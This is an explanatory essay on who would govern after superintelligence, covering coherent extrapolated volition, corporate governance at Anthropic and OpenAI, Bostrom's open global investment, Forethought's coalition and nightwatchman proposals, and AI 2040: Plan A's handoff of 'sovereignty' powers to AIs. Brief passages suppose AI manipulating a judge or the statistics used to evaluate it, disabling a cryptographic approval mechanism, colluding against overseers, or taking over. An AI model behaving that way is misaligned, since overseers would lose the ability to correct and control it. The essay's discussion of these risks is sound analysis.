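Choosing whose wishes to count is already a political decision, and Yudkowsky admits in the 2004 essay that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". A reader of Arbital listed some alternatives to giving everyone alive equal weight, such as counting all humans who have ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence. Equal weight would greatly reduce the power of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it may not keep them from fighting over the project. Yudkowsky replies that living people are the simplest group to agree on, and the only ones who can object if the programmers exclude them.

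Giving everyone equal weight could go badly if most people turned out to be selfish even after reflection. They might want the right to own conscious artificial beings as slaves. Arbital proposes that the AI also work out the idealized wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and use them to accept or reject the result. If the contributors would reject it, the AI runs the procedure again, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might protect the artificial beings, but it gives only the contributors a veto.

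The method of combining wishes can also fail when nearly everyone is decent. One method, based on an idea of Bostrom's, has representatives of different views bargain, and if they reach no deal, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, then for everybody else the value of reaching no deal is

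0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99 per cent would rather give up the entire future than risk having no deal. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on Arbital that it rules out a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

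*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, also describes a decentralized version, in which each person has an AI that extrapolates their own wishes and the AIs bargain with one another. This version doesn't require a single account of what humanity wants, but it can't catch a moral error that everyone shares, and an AI that represents someone's wishes may also subtly shape them. Yudkowsky would not start with this version because people could never reverse the choice. A collective procedure can decide to give everyone their own AI, but separate AIs have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact.

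### Checking the answer

According to the 2026 survey, nobody can verify in advance that an extrapolation matches what people would really endorse. Looking at the predicted result helps only a little. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much in the America of 2000, including interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky is sure that something in any good future would horrify people today. Programmers who look at the result will be tempted to change whatever they dislike, but if they don't look, they could miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips.

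His compromise is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer. A judge would notice a world of paperclips, but could easily miss a subtler error or reject a good future because it seemed strange. Seeing the prediction might even damage or manipulate the judge's mind.

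### Why plans rarely mention CEV

None of the nine plans graded earlier relies on CEV. In the 2026 discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one participant was dismayed at how rarely people now bring it up. Another had left it out of the plan because they thought each idea should fit into a paragraph that a reasonably smart reader would accept as fair, and they had no such paragraph for CEV. Some supporters of CEV think superintelligence is too close for anyone to attempt CEV first.

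*I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* describes a change in expectations. A decade ago, its writer assumed that the solution to alignment would look something like CEV and that the resulting AI would recognize factory farming as wrong.

Others have suggested writing principles down. *Constitutions for ASI?*, an early 2025 essay by ukc10014 listed on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* topic page, describes a constitution that, unlike the one Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, would be meant for superintelligence, whoever built it. The document would be short, because people know so little about the situations it would have to cover, and it would not favor humans over other species or AIs. It might also include a request that a superintelligence spend at least a tiny share of its resources on kindness to weaker beings.

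People and language models would criticize successive drafts of the constitution. An early draft by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 opens with "We, the superintelligent entities". The essay acknowledges that a few pages in an enormous body of training data might not affect what an AI does, and suggests testing this by comparing simulated systems with and without the constitution.

Giving a superintelligence a written constitution returns to the direct approach that CEV was designed to avoid. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that an AI with ten written principles would disregard everything those principles left out. He thought that humanity's idealized wishes might well produce a bill of rights, but he refused to write one himself because he guessed that at least three of any ten rights he chose would be wrong. People could correct such errors if they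 could amend the constitution later, but a superintelligence that treated the first version as final would make the errors permanent.

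## Proposals for who governs after superintelligence

People can amend a constitution for superintelligence only if somebody has the authority to do it. If no plan specifies who has that authority, company law and force will determine it. Whoever legally controls the first company to build a superintelligence will direct it, unless a government intervenes.

### The default

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, but people who buy its shares get almost no control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's October filing creates a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and no right to profits. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes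 are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' vote decides the other three. The trust has five seats but currently only four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

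A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It owns 26 per cent of the shares and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Its safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, but the chief executive or a designated alternative ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year of this arrangement, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment does not specify who the operator is.

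Legal power may not be enough in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors behind the firing left. An independent review concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. Even so, the episode shows how hard it can be for directors to use their strongest power, firing the chief executive, when the staff support that person.

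Nobody designed OpenAI's or Anthropic's governance structure to decide what a superintelligence is for, or who should command a system that could overpower a state. The rules determine who elects directors and, at OpenAI, who can block a release. Frazier saw no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving its board the final say, even on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

Governments would share control by default because they can overrule companies. The United States government already has a great deal of control over private defense contractors. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own employees in their factories, and can make them fill its orders first. It could use the same powers on an AI company. Without a better plan, a few founders, trustees or directors would share control of superintelligence with one national government,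 on terms negotiated during the crisis.

### Open global investment

One proposal keeps AI companies in charge but spreads their ownership around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which a single publicly traded American corporation leads AGI development. People and governments everywhere, including rival governments of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The American government would regulate the corporation but promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The model could also work with several competing companies, and Bostrom does not say which version is better.

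Bostrom's main reason is that property rights are already backed by well-tested laws and courts, while a new world body would be slow to set up and might not work. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the arrangement. A government that owns part of the leading company has less reason to race against it or sabotage it, although he accepts that this wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

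The company would decide what to build and sell, and the American government could block it. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate AI within their own borders, and perhaps sue if the company neglected a public mission written into its charter. Bostrom expects these checks to weaken if AI improves very fast. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. The result would then depend heavily on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions. Officials could work inside the company to keep up, but their presence would also make a government takeover easier.

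Shareholders would receive the profits, governments would tax them, and charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. Bostrom argues that this is fairer than a nationalized American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they owned the project in equal shares and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be

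1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which makes open investment slightly more equal than the nationalized project, and it would include many more people. But open investment is less equal by another common measure, the share owned by the top 1 per cent. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger share of its stocks, while 1 per cent of humanity would own at most 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24 per cent, of the nationalized project.

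Anthropic's new stock shows that a company can share its profits with the public without sharing control. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Bostrom allows for classes of shares with unequal votes, but ideally he wants both profits and votes to be spread widely.

The American government might break its promises and seize the company. To discourage this, the company could put some data centers abroad, where other countries could seize them in return. Bostrom also suggests that several countries hold cryptographic keys, and that data centers run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. If nine countries held keys and four approvals were required, the data centers would keep running if five countries withheld approval, but would shut down if a sixth did. This might protect investors for a while,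 but it would be much less reliable once the government had a superintelligence that could disable the approval mechanism or design data centers without it.

Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he expects people will need new ideas about government and hopes they will have superintelligent advisers. His proposal is therefore mainly about who should hold power when people face the larger decisions.

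### When the first project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that its author describes as work in progress, considers what happens if there is no period of shared power. The project that first builds AGI would have to decide what rules to train into it, and its governing board would probably keep the final say over those rules. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control that too. The board might then automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It would then govern the world, even if no one had intended this, unless others stopped it in time or it chose to give the power back.

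An AI project's chance of becoming a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project relies on outsiders such as chip suppliers. It also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state can monitor it and take it over by force. Nobody can do that to a state, although other countries could threaten war or cut off equipment for making chips.

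Forethought thinks this scenario, if it is realistic, strengthens the case for a project that several democratic governments run together. The governments would operate under a temporary agreement with fixed and weighted votes, and countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and does not claim that such a project is best all things considered.

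The argument against a private project is that corporate governance isn't meant to restrain political power. Even if the AI answers to the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, conspire with them or ignore them. This became more plausible in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days. Altman needed the support of employees to return, but a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce might not need such support.

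Government projects can also escape democratic control. As Bostrom points out, only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. The choice between public and private control therefore depends partly on whether governments are more likely to lose control of a company than voters are to lose control of their government. To guard against voters losing control, Forethought proposes involving several governments, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

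It gives two main reasons for leaving out most countries. The first is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and pushing for a global democracy might lead it to go ahead alone. The second is that including everyone adds less than it seems to. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. Comparing multiples is reasonable for the variety of moral views in charge, which may grow slowly as more people join, but it works poorly for fairness, because each of the billions left out has the same complaint.

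A more controversial reason is that rule by a strong leader or the military has less support in the countries most likely to join the project. Only 31 per cent of people there thought it would be a good way to govern, compared with 64 per cent across the 24 countries surveyed.

The coalition would keep each member's share of the vote fixed, because after AGI a country could otherwise outvote everyone else by multiplying its population, for instance by creating digital citizens. It would also weight the votes, because with one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change.

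The note says little about what would happen if the coalition refused to give up power when its agreement expired. A binding promise to renegotiate is worth less if nobody outside the coalition can enforce it. A coalition with the whole chip supply chain and most of the world's military power would be harder to attack, but also harder for outsiders to resist. Its members would have to restrain one another, which they could do only if none of them could operate the AI alone.

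### What any proposal should achieve

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change whatever political views a person already has. They don't name anyone to hold authority, but they arrive at twelve goals for any proposal, in four groups: using the new opportunities safely, sharing the results, managing the creation of new minds, and making decisions well.

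One argument for sharing the benefits is that everyone shares the danger. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if superintelligence goes wrong, so in fairness she should gain something if it goes well. Compensating everyone could take only a small share of a much larger economy. If the world economy doubled about six times, to about $6 quadrillion a year, 5 per cent of it would give each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an annual income of $40,000.

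When the giver is so rich, whether it gives anything at all matters more than whether it gives 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. It may require little, but it isn't guaranteed. The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and gave about 0.025 per cent of that amount, or $41 million, in grants that year. This is a weak guide to its later giving, because a new and growing stake in a company is hard to spend quickly.

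A similar argument applies to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. As long as nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, most people would therefore benefit from an agreement that guarantees everyone some power. Once the likely winners know who they are, they will have less reason to sign it.

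Some of the twelve goals conflict. One is that if the world is heading for catastrophe, someone should be able to stabilize it, perhaps by establishing a single authority that nobody can overthrow. Another is that power should not become more concentrated than necessary. Bostrom's investment model and Forethought's coalition make different compromises between such goals:

| Goal | Open global investment | Coalition of democracies |
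|---|---|---|
| Everyone at risk gets some benefit | Likely through taxes and charity, but not guaranteed | Promised, including to countries outside |
| Existing institutions survive the change | Strong, because it relies on existing companies and laws | Weaker, because a new body gains great power |
| Someone can act quickly in a crisis | The company can, but regulators may lag behind | Only if the members agree quickly |
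| Creating new people doesn't buy votes | True of shares, but not of national elections | True between countries, but not within them |

A digital mind might copy itself thousands of times before an election. Bostrom and colleagues think a democracy that gives such minds the vote has three choices: deny some of them equal votes, restrict the creation of new ones, or let rich people buy elections by paying for copies. One possible rule would make votes hereditary. A mind that made one copy of itself would keep half a vote and give the other half to the copy, so copying would bring no extra voting power.

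Persuasion could be a problem even with a fixed number of voters, because a sufficiently capable AI might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Shareholders, voters and governments all exercise power by agreeing or refusing, so their consent would then mean much less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting a person's consent only if that person had a qualified AI adviser.

### Doing without a single director

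If everyone had such an adviser, perhaps nobody would need to direct superintelligence on behalf of the whole world. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes several futures of this kind. The one its author finds most attractive, liberal pluralism, resembles Nozick's meta-utopia of self-governing communities, where members' right to leave is the main check on leaders.

Communities would still affect one another, and AI representatives could bargain on their behalf. Suppose an airline would earn $50,000 from a night flight, and 10,000 residents would each pay $20 to stop it. Together they would pay $200,000, so both sides could gain if the residents paid the airline to cancel. In practice nobody can organize 10,000 people over one flight, but their AI representatives might arrange the deal in seconds.

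The deal is not necessarily fair, because who pays depends on the rights each side starts with. The flight stops either way, but each resident has to pay a little over $5 if the airline starts with a right to fly, and nothing if the residents start with a right to quiet. If the owners of the first superintelligence start with nearly everything, even perfectly efficient bargaining could leave them with it. Some disputes are also hard to settle by payment, such as two religious groups claiming the same holy site. The usual suggestion is a lottery, but someone would have to run it and make the loser accept the result.

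Another way to share is to give people with different values different parts of the universe. Many people care most about family, home and sacred places, which they can have on Earth or nearby. Others care about creating as much value as possible and could use distant galaxies. In one such plan, stratified utopia, both groups get about 99 per cent of what they want. The plan works less well for people who want everything, because they will eventually want the resources that others are living on.

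A "cosmic bargain" would divide the universe between humans and AI, with humans keeping a limited part. It is meant for a world in which AI could take everything, so it is unclear why the AI would agree or keep its promise. People who understood an AI's thinking well enough to trust its promise could probably have built an aligned AI instead.

Exit rights also depend on enforcement. If a community's leaders stop people from leaving, someone stronger has to overrule them, and nobody can be free to leave that enforcer's authority. The state does this in liberal countries today. After superintelligence, the enforcer might have to overrule communities that have very powerful AI of their own, and an enforcer that strong could dominate everyone else. It might also have to control what kinds of minds people create, because a community could design digital people who never want to leave, however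 badly it treats them.

A rule that guarantees exit has to be very hard to change, so it is a mild form of lock-in. Constitutions are a partial solution, since large majorities can still amend them. Having several enforcers share responsibility for the rule might also help if defending a community is easier than attacking it. If attack is easier, this arrangement may not last, and people may reluctantly prefer one central power. The survey treats pluralism as open to reconsideration if good enough defensive technology turns out to be impossible.

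The survey also finds that positive visions usually describe a stable world and skip the dangerous years before it, when AI may already be automating research but the means to bargain and enforce agreements don't yet exist. Most of the nine plans graded earlier have the opposite gap, since they describe the transition but not the world that follows. *AI 2040: Plan A* is unusual in continuing as far as a division of authority. The transition matters because groups might scramble for control before AI makes everyone rich, and promises of future abundance can prevent this only if people believe them in time. The survey recommends early development of tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that agreements are kept, since almost every vision would need them.

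### Governing what nobody understands

Shareholders, allied governments and communities with AI representatives all have to judge whether the AI is serving them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. To test what happens without that similarity, it imagines a superintelligence with limited constitutional authority, for instance over monitoring catastrophic risks, that sincerely tries to do its job. Four of six requirements for good government fail because of the gap in ability:

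- Legitimacy: citizens can't judge reasons that they can't follow.
- Freedom from domination: they can't effectively challenge a system that far outperforms them.
- Limited scope: a system that does everything better tends to acquire more and more tasks.
- Resilience: if one system does so much, its failure is a catastrophe.

According to the paper, better institutions might solve the problems of scope and resilience, but those of legitimacy and domination require new political theory. The paper predicts that the remaining requirements, accountability and openness to correction, will depend largely on technical progress.

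Its most useful point is that safeguards could fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its officials, check inflation, and replace the people in charge. But the safeguards on a superintelligence all depend on overseers being able to judge its work, so they would all weaken if overseers lost that ability.

This argument is about AI that holds authority, whereas Bostrom and Forethought give authority to people. It can still apply to people who depend on AI for advice. If ten governments vote on whether a new system is safe, and all rely on the same AI's analysis, one error could mislead all ten. AI representatives in a pluralist world would have the same weakness if they were all copies of one model.

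One reply is that people can judge an AI's decisions by their results without understanding its reasoning, much as patients judge doctors. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Judging by results works less well if the AI can influence the statistics people use to judge it, and hardly at all for a single irreversible decision, because there is no earlier record to check.

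A second reply is that AI might be able to make itself understood. The paper distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools could reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access, and predicts that superintelligence will involve a lot of the second kind. But people can often check an answer they could never have found, as with a difficult puzzle, and an aligned AI could look for answers that people can check. This would help much more with engineering than with questions of value.

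Overseers could also use several AI systems with different goals to check one another, as the paper itself suggests. The systems would have to differ enough not to share the same faults, and they would have to resist cooperating against the people they serve.

People could instead limit AI to giving advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, but not use it to determine the sentence. That limit makes sense because a judge can form an independent opinion. The limit would be harder to maintain if the adviser were nearly always right, because overruling it would look reckless.

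A superintelligence might also accept limits willingly because it saw that good government depends on trust. Cincinnatus is a human precedent. The Romans made him dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. But Roman dictators lived among people who could punish them for staying in power.

Critics could object that the paper's conclusion follows from its choice of tests, since it takes them from democratic theory and applies them to something no citizen could match. The paper replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't rule out everything. This is fair, but someone who judges governments only by their outcomes could still reject the tests for legitimacy and domination.

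The problem of keeping the AI's scope limited is harder to dismiss, because its scope could grow without anyone breaking a rule. A legislature that sees AI manage one field well may lawfully give it another, and each step would have democratic approval. Regular votes on renewing the AI's powers could slow this, as could an independent body with the authority to enforce the limits. Advisory checks are weaker. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a proposed law on collective action by workers exceeded the EU's role. The European Commission did not accept their objection and withdrew the proposal only because it lacked political support. Proposals to extend the powers of a superintelligence with a long record of success would usually have that support.

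## How AI 2040: Plan A ends

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would deliberately give AIs a limited kind of authority, and it describes who would own the galaxies. Its endgame is the most detailed of any published transition plan, although much of the detail is in an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new plan, explains how the plan's parts fit together in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

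### The route to 2040

Around 2030, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. They track down about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, developers also have to publish their research, which lets other companies and countries catch up. Each side puts new data centers where the other can destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia, so neither side keeps the extra computing power if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s, AIs reach the level of the best human experts, and the governments stop there. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" gives everyone an income. Billions of AIs work on alignment inside secure data centers.

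Alexander gives several reasons to end the pause within a decade or two. The agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties often have. Either side could use hidden chips to build something dangerous, and better chips would eventually let small groups do the same. The pause can still continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Larsen and colleagues give a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like this plan, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they do. These figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that humanity adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

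### Debating what AIs should value

During the pause, people also have to decide what values the AIs should have. Alexander describes this as something between research and debate. People might want AIs to obey governments, to follow the general will of humanity, or to look for moral truths on their own.

They would have better tools for this debate than people have now. Larsen and colleagues hope that voters, politicians and journalists will use AI forecasters to judge where a policy would lead. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders could check which values go into them. This would make it much harder to hide a model's loyalty to a chief executive.

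In a five-year pause, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would do 500 years of thinking, but people would have only five years to change their minds. Kokotajlo expects society to change at a rate somewhere between human and AI speed. If Torges is right about how slowly people's values change, many people would still be reflecting when the pause ended.

The debate doesn't have to end in agreement. Alexander expects each country with AIs to give them its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining in ways that people couldn't follow. This avoids a fight over a single official morality, but it protects people less from their own government than from other countries. A ruler who wanted an obedient national AI would have to build it in full view, and might do so anyway. Alexander also describes most countries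 as observers to the agreement who don't quite have a vote.

### The handoff

Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. This covers powers that could destroy the world or overthrow a state, such as control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. An American president could still set taxes, but the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to help anyone attempt a coup or launch a nuclear strike for no reason.

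The argument for the handoff is that once AIs are aligned, the main dangers come from people. People start wars, cheat on agreements and abandon them, so an aligned AI should have the final say over the means of doing these things. The handoff also removes the need to hurry. The AIs in the scenario start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. If the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure a superintelligence would be aligned, people should give them that time.

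Redwood Research's proposal was nearly the reverse, with AIs running research and strategy but remaining corrigible to humans. An AI with the final say over nuclear weapons can't be fully corrigible, because anyone who could correct it could also make it launch them. So the handoff would be very hard to undo, and the conditions for safe deference would have to hold almost perfectly. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a minimum level of ability for a handoff, at which AIs can automate AI research and continuing safety work. But Larsen and colleagues wrote that roadmap for a world with much less time to prepare than Plan A allows.

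The boundary between the two layers is clear for an unprovoked nuclear strike, but not in every case. Suppose a president declares an emergency and sends troops to close the legislature, and the supreme court rules by one vote that the order is lawful. The AI has to decide whether this is a coup, and nobody can overrule it. An AI that interpreted its powers broadly would end up governing the country, while one that interpreted them narrowly might let a dictator take over legally.

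Some readers also questioned the timing. One asked why such a fast and centralized handoff was necessary if everything was going well by 2038, and objected to the plan's dismissal of a long reflection as a "Long Memetic War". The plan partly supports this objection. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make governments very confident that nobody is running a secret AI project. That would mostly remove one of the main reasons to hurry, although the agreement could still collapse for other reasons.

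Another reader pointed out that the plan treats China as a single actor. The agreement would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer, but could take a great deal of power from the country's leaders. Someone replied that those leaders would be in more danger if they lost the race to the United States. That might persuade them to sign a treaty in 2030, but it is a weaker reason to give up command of their missiles in 2040, because nobody would be racing by then.

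### Who gets the galaxies

Once superintelligence exists, it solves whichever philosophical problems have solutions and helps human governments plan humanity's expansion into space. Alexander reports that the team kept this part out of the main text because they worried policymakers in Washington would find it too weird, particularly the details of which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. One reader suspected that much of the plan was still too "out there" to persuade politicians. The worry about seeming too weird may help explain why so few plans have an endgame, since other authors may have ideas about one but prefer not to publish them.

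In the epilogue, delegates negotiate a treaty for the universe. Everyone receives a claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach, and may sell it. Universal rights forbid slavery and torture. About 10 per cent of the resources go to people who behaved altruistically.

A ten-billionth of the universe is a great deal. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies people could settle at about 4 billion, or half a galaxy for each of the 8 billion people alive. A higher estimate is equivalent to 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or two and a half per person.

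People have divided unknown territory quickly before. *Carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, without maps and before anyone had established that he had found a new continent. The line is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. The people already living in the Americas had no part in the negotiations. Plan A is far more inclusive, but people born after the division would presumably depend on what the first owners left them.

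Broad ownership would also give people with rigid or cruel beliefs a large part of the universe. One reader thought rules against slavery and torture fell far short of solving this, because a fanatic could obey them and still waste a galaxy, or tell an AI to keep everyone in it faithful to one religion. Another replied that the alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would win, and that agreeing to tolerate one another had worked better than most other ways of ending religious wars.

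### A nightwatchman on every probe

Universal rights need an enforcer, even in settlements millions of light-years away. The space supplement suggests in passing that every probe sent to another star could carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops settlers from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a fuller proposal. The name comes from Nozick's minimal state, which is limited to protecting property, enforcing contracts and defending people from attack.

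Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to protect property and to prevent certain very serious harms. Settlers could waste whole stars' worth of energy racing one another to claim galaxies, or create suffering on an enormous scale. They might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. One researcher Forethought cites puts the chance that an advanced civilization could do this deliberately at about 25 per cent.

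Even tiny risks add up across so many settlements. If people settled a million stars in each of a billion galaxies, and each settlement had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, there would be about 1,000 disasters.

Punishing offenders afterwards wouldn't work at these distances. Historical empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth makes a deal with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his own side of the bargain for 2 million years before he finds out. A conqueror could hold a galaxy for millions of years before its neighbors heard, and they might then strengthen their own defenses instead of helping. An enforcer would therefore have to travel with the settlers and stop violations before they happened.

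Each nightwatchman would remain the strongest power in its settlement. It would watch large industrial sites, stop anyone from building an AI that could challenge it, and prevent any dangerous probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements and perhaps collect taxes. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. A nightwatchman that left late might never catch up with earlier settlers, so the system would have to be ready before the first fast probe departed.

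Legitimate authorities could change the rules by sending updates. If people voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would start to enforce it, and if scientists found a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would learn to watch for it. Forethought leaves open who should vote. The updates couldn't travel faster than light, so a settlement a billion light-years away would follow the old rules for at least a billion years. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving updates.

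Forethought acknowledges that the proposal is itself a lock-in event. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while dangerous people will get around rules that are too narrow and rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought thinks the proposal may involve close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, and wants people to reflect carefully before settling on any final rules. It would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only those rules.

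Designers would also have to choose how much the nightwatchmen should differ. Suppose any design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If all the nightwatchmen share one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 per cent, but each flaw affects only a hundredth of the settlements. Variety therefore limits the damage from theft or cruelty, but it raises the risk from vacuum decay, because a single failure could destroy everything within reach.

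### One galaxy against a thousand

A nightwatchman would protect property no matter how unequally it was distributed. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue treats a permanent underclass as tolerable as long as its members are rich by today's standards. Its author ranks Plan A's future as a whole among the best 5 per cent of the outcomes they expect, and would be grateful for it, but they think people should refuse to accept the permanent underclass.

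On Earth, a very rich person's extra money mostly buys luxuries, which matter less the more they have. In the distant future, extra resources could extend a person's life. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so someone who owned a thousand could live about a thousand times as long as someone who owned one. The essay describes owning only one galaxy as a sentence to die roughly 1,000 times sooner because of who happened to be rich when AGI arrived.

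Both lives would be extremely long. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If someone could store all the energy that a galaxy of 100 billion Sun-like stars gives off in 10 billion years, they could run one brain for about 10⁴⁶ years. The owner of a thousand such galaxies could run one for 10⁴⁹ years. To someone who thinks every extra year is worth as much as the last, the poorer person misses out on almost everything, but the difference matters much less to someone who thinks a life can be long enough.

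Equal shares can still lead to large inequalities if people can sell them. Suppose 2,000 people start with one galaxy each, and 999 of them sell to another person in the group, who then owns 1,000 galaxies, half the total. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

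The owners of galaxies might demand more. One reader doubted there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If buyers spent everything people own today, about $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies, they could pay $25,000 for each. Plan A's economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, and if wealth grew as fast, the price could reach $5 million. That is only about three years of the citizen's dividend, which reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. Many Russians sold because they needed cash, and these owners wouldn't need it. Still, someone who never plans to leave Earth might trade a distant galaxy for a house by the sea.

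The prospect of permanent inequality could also affect how people behave now. If they expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement describes a similar danger, that people will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The share for altruists might encourage better behavior, but the essay predicts that people will learn to look altruistic and that fear of permanent poverty will motivate them more than the hope of a prize.

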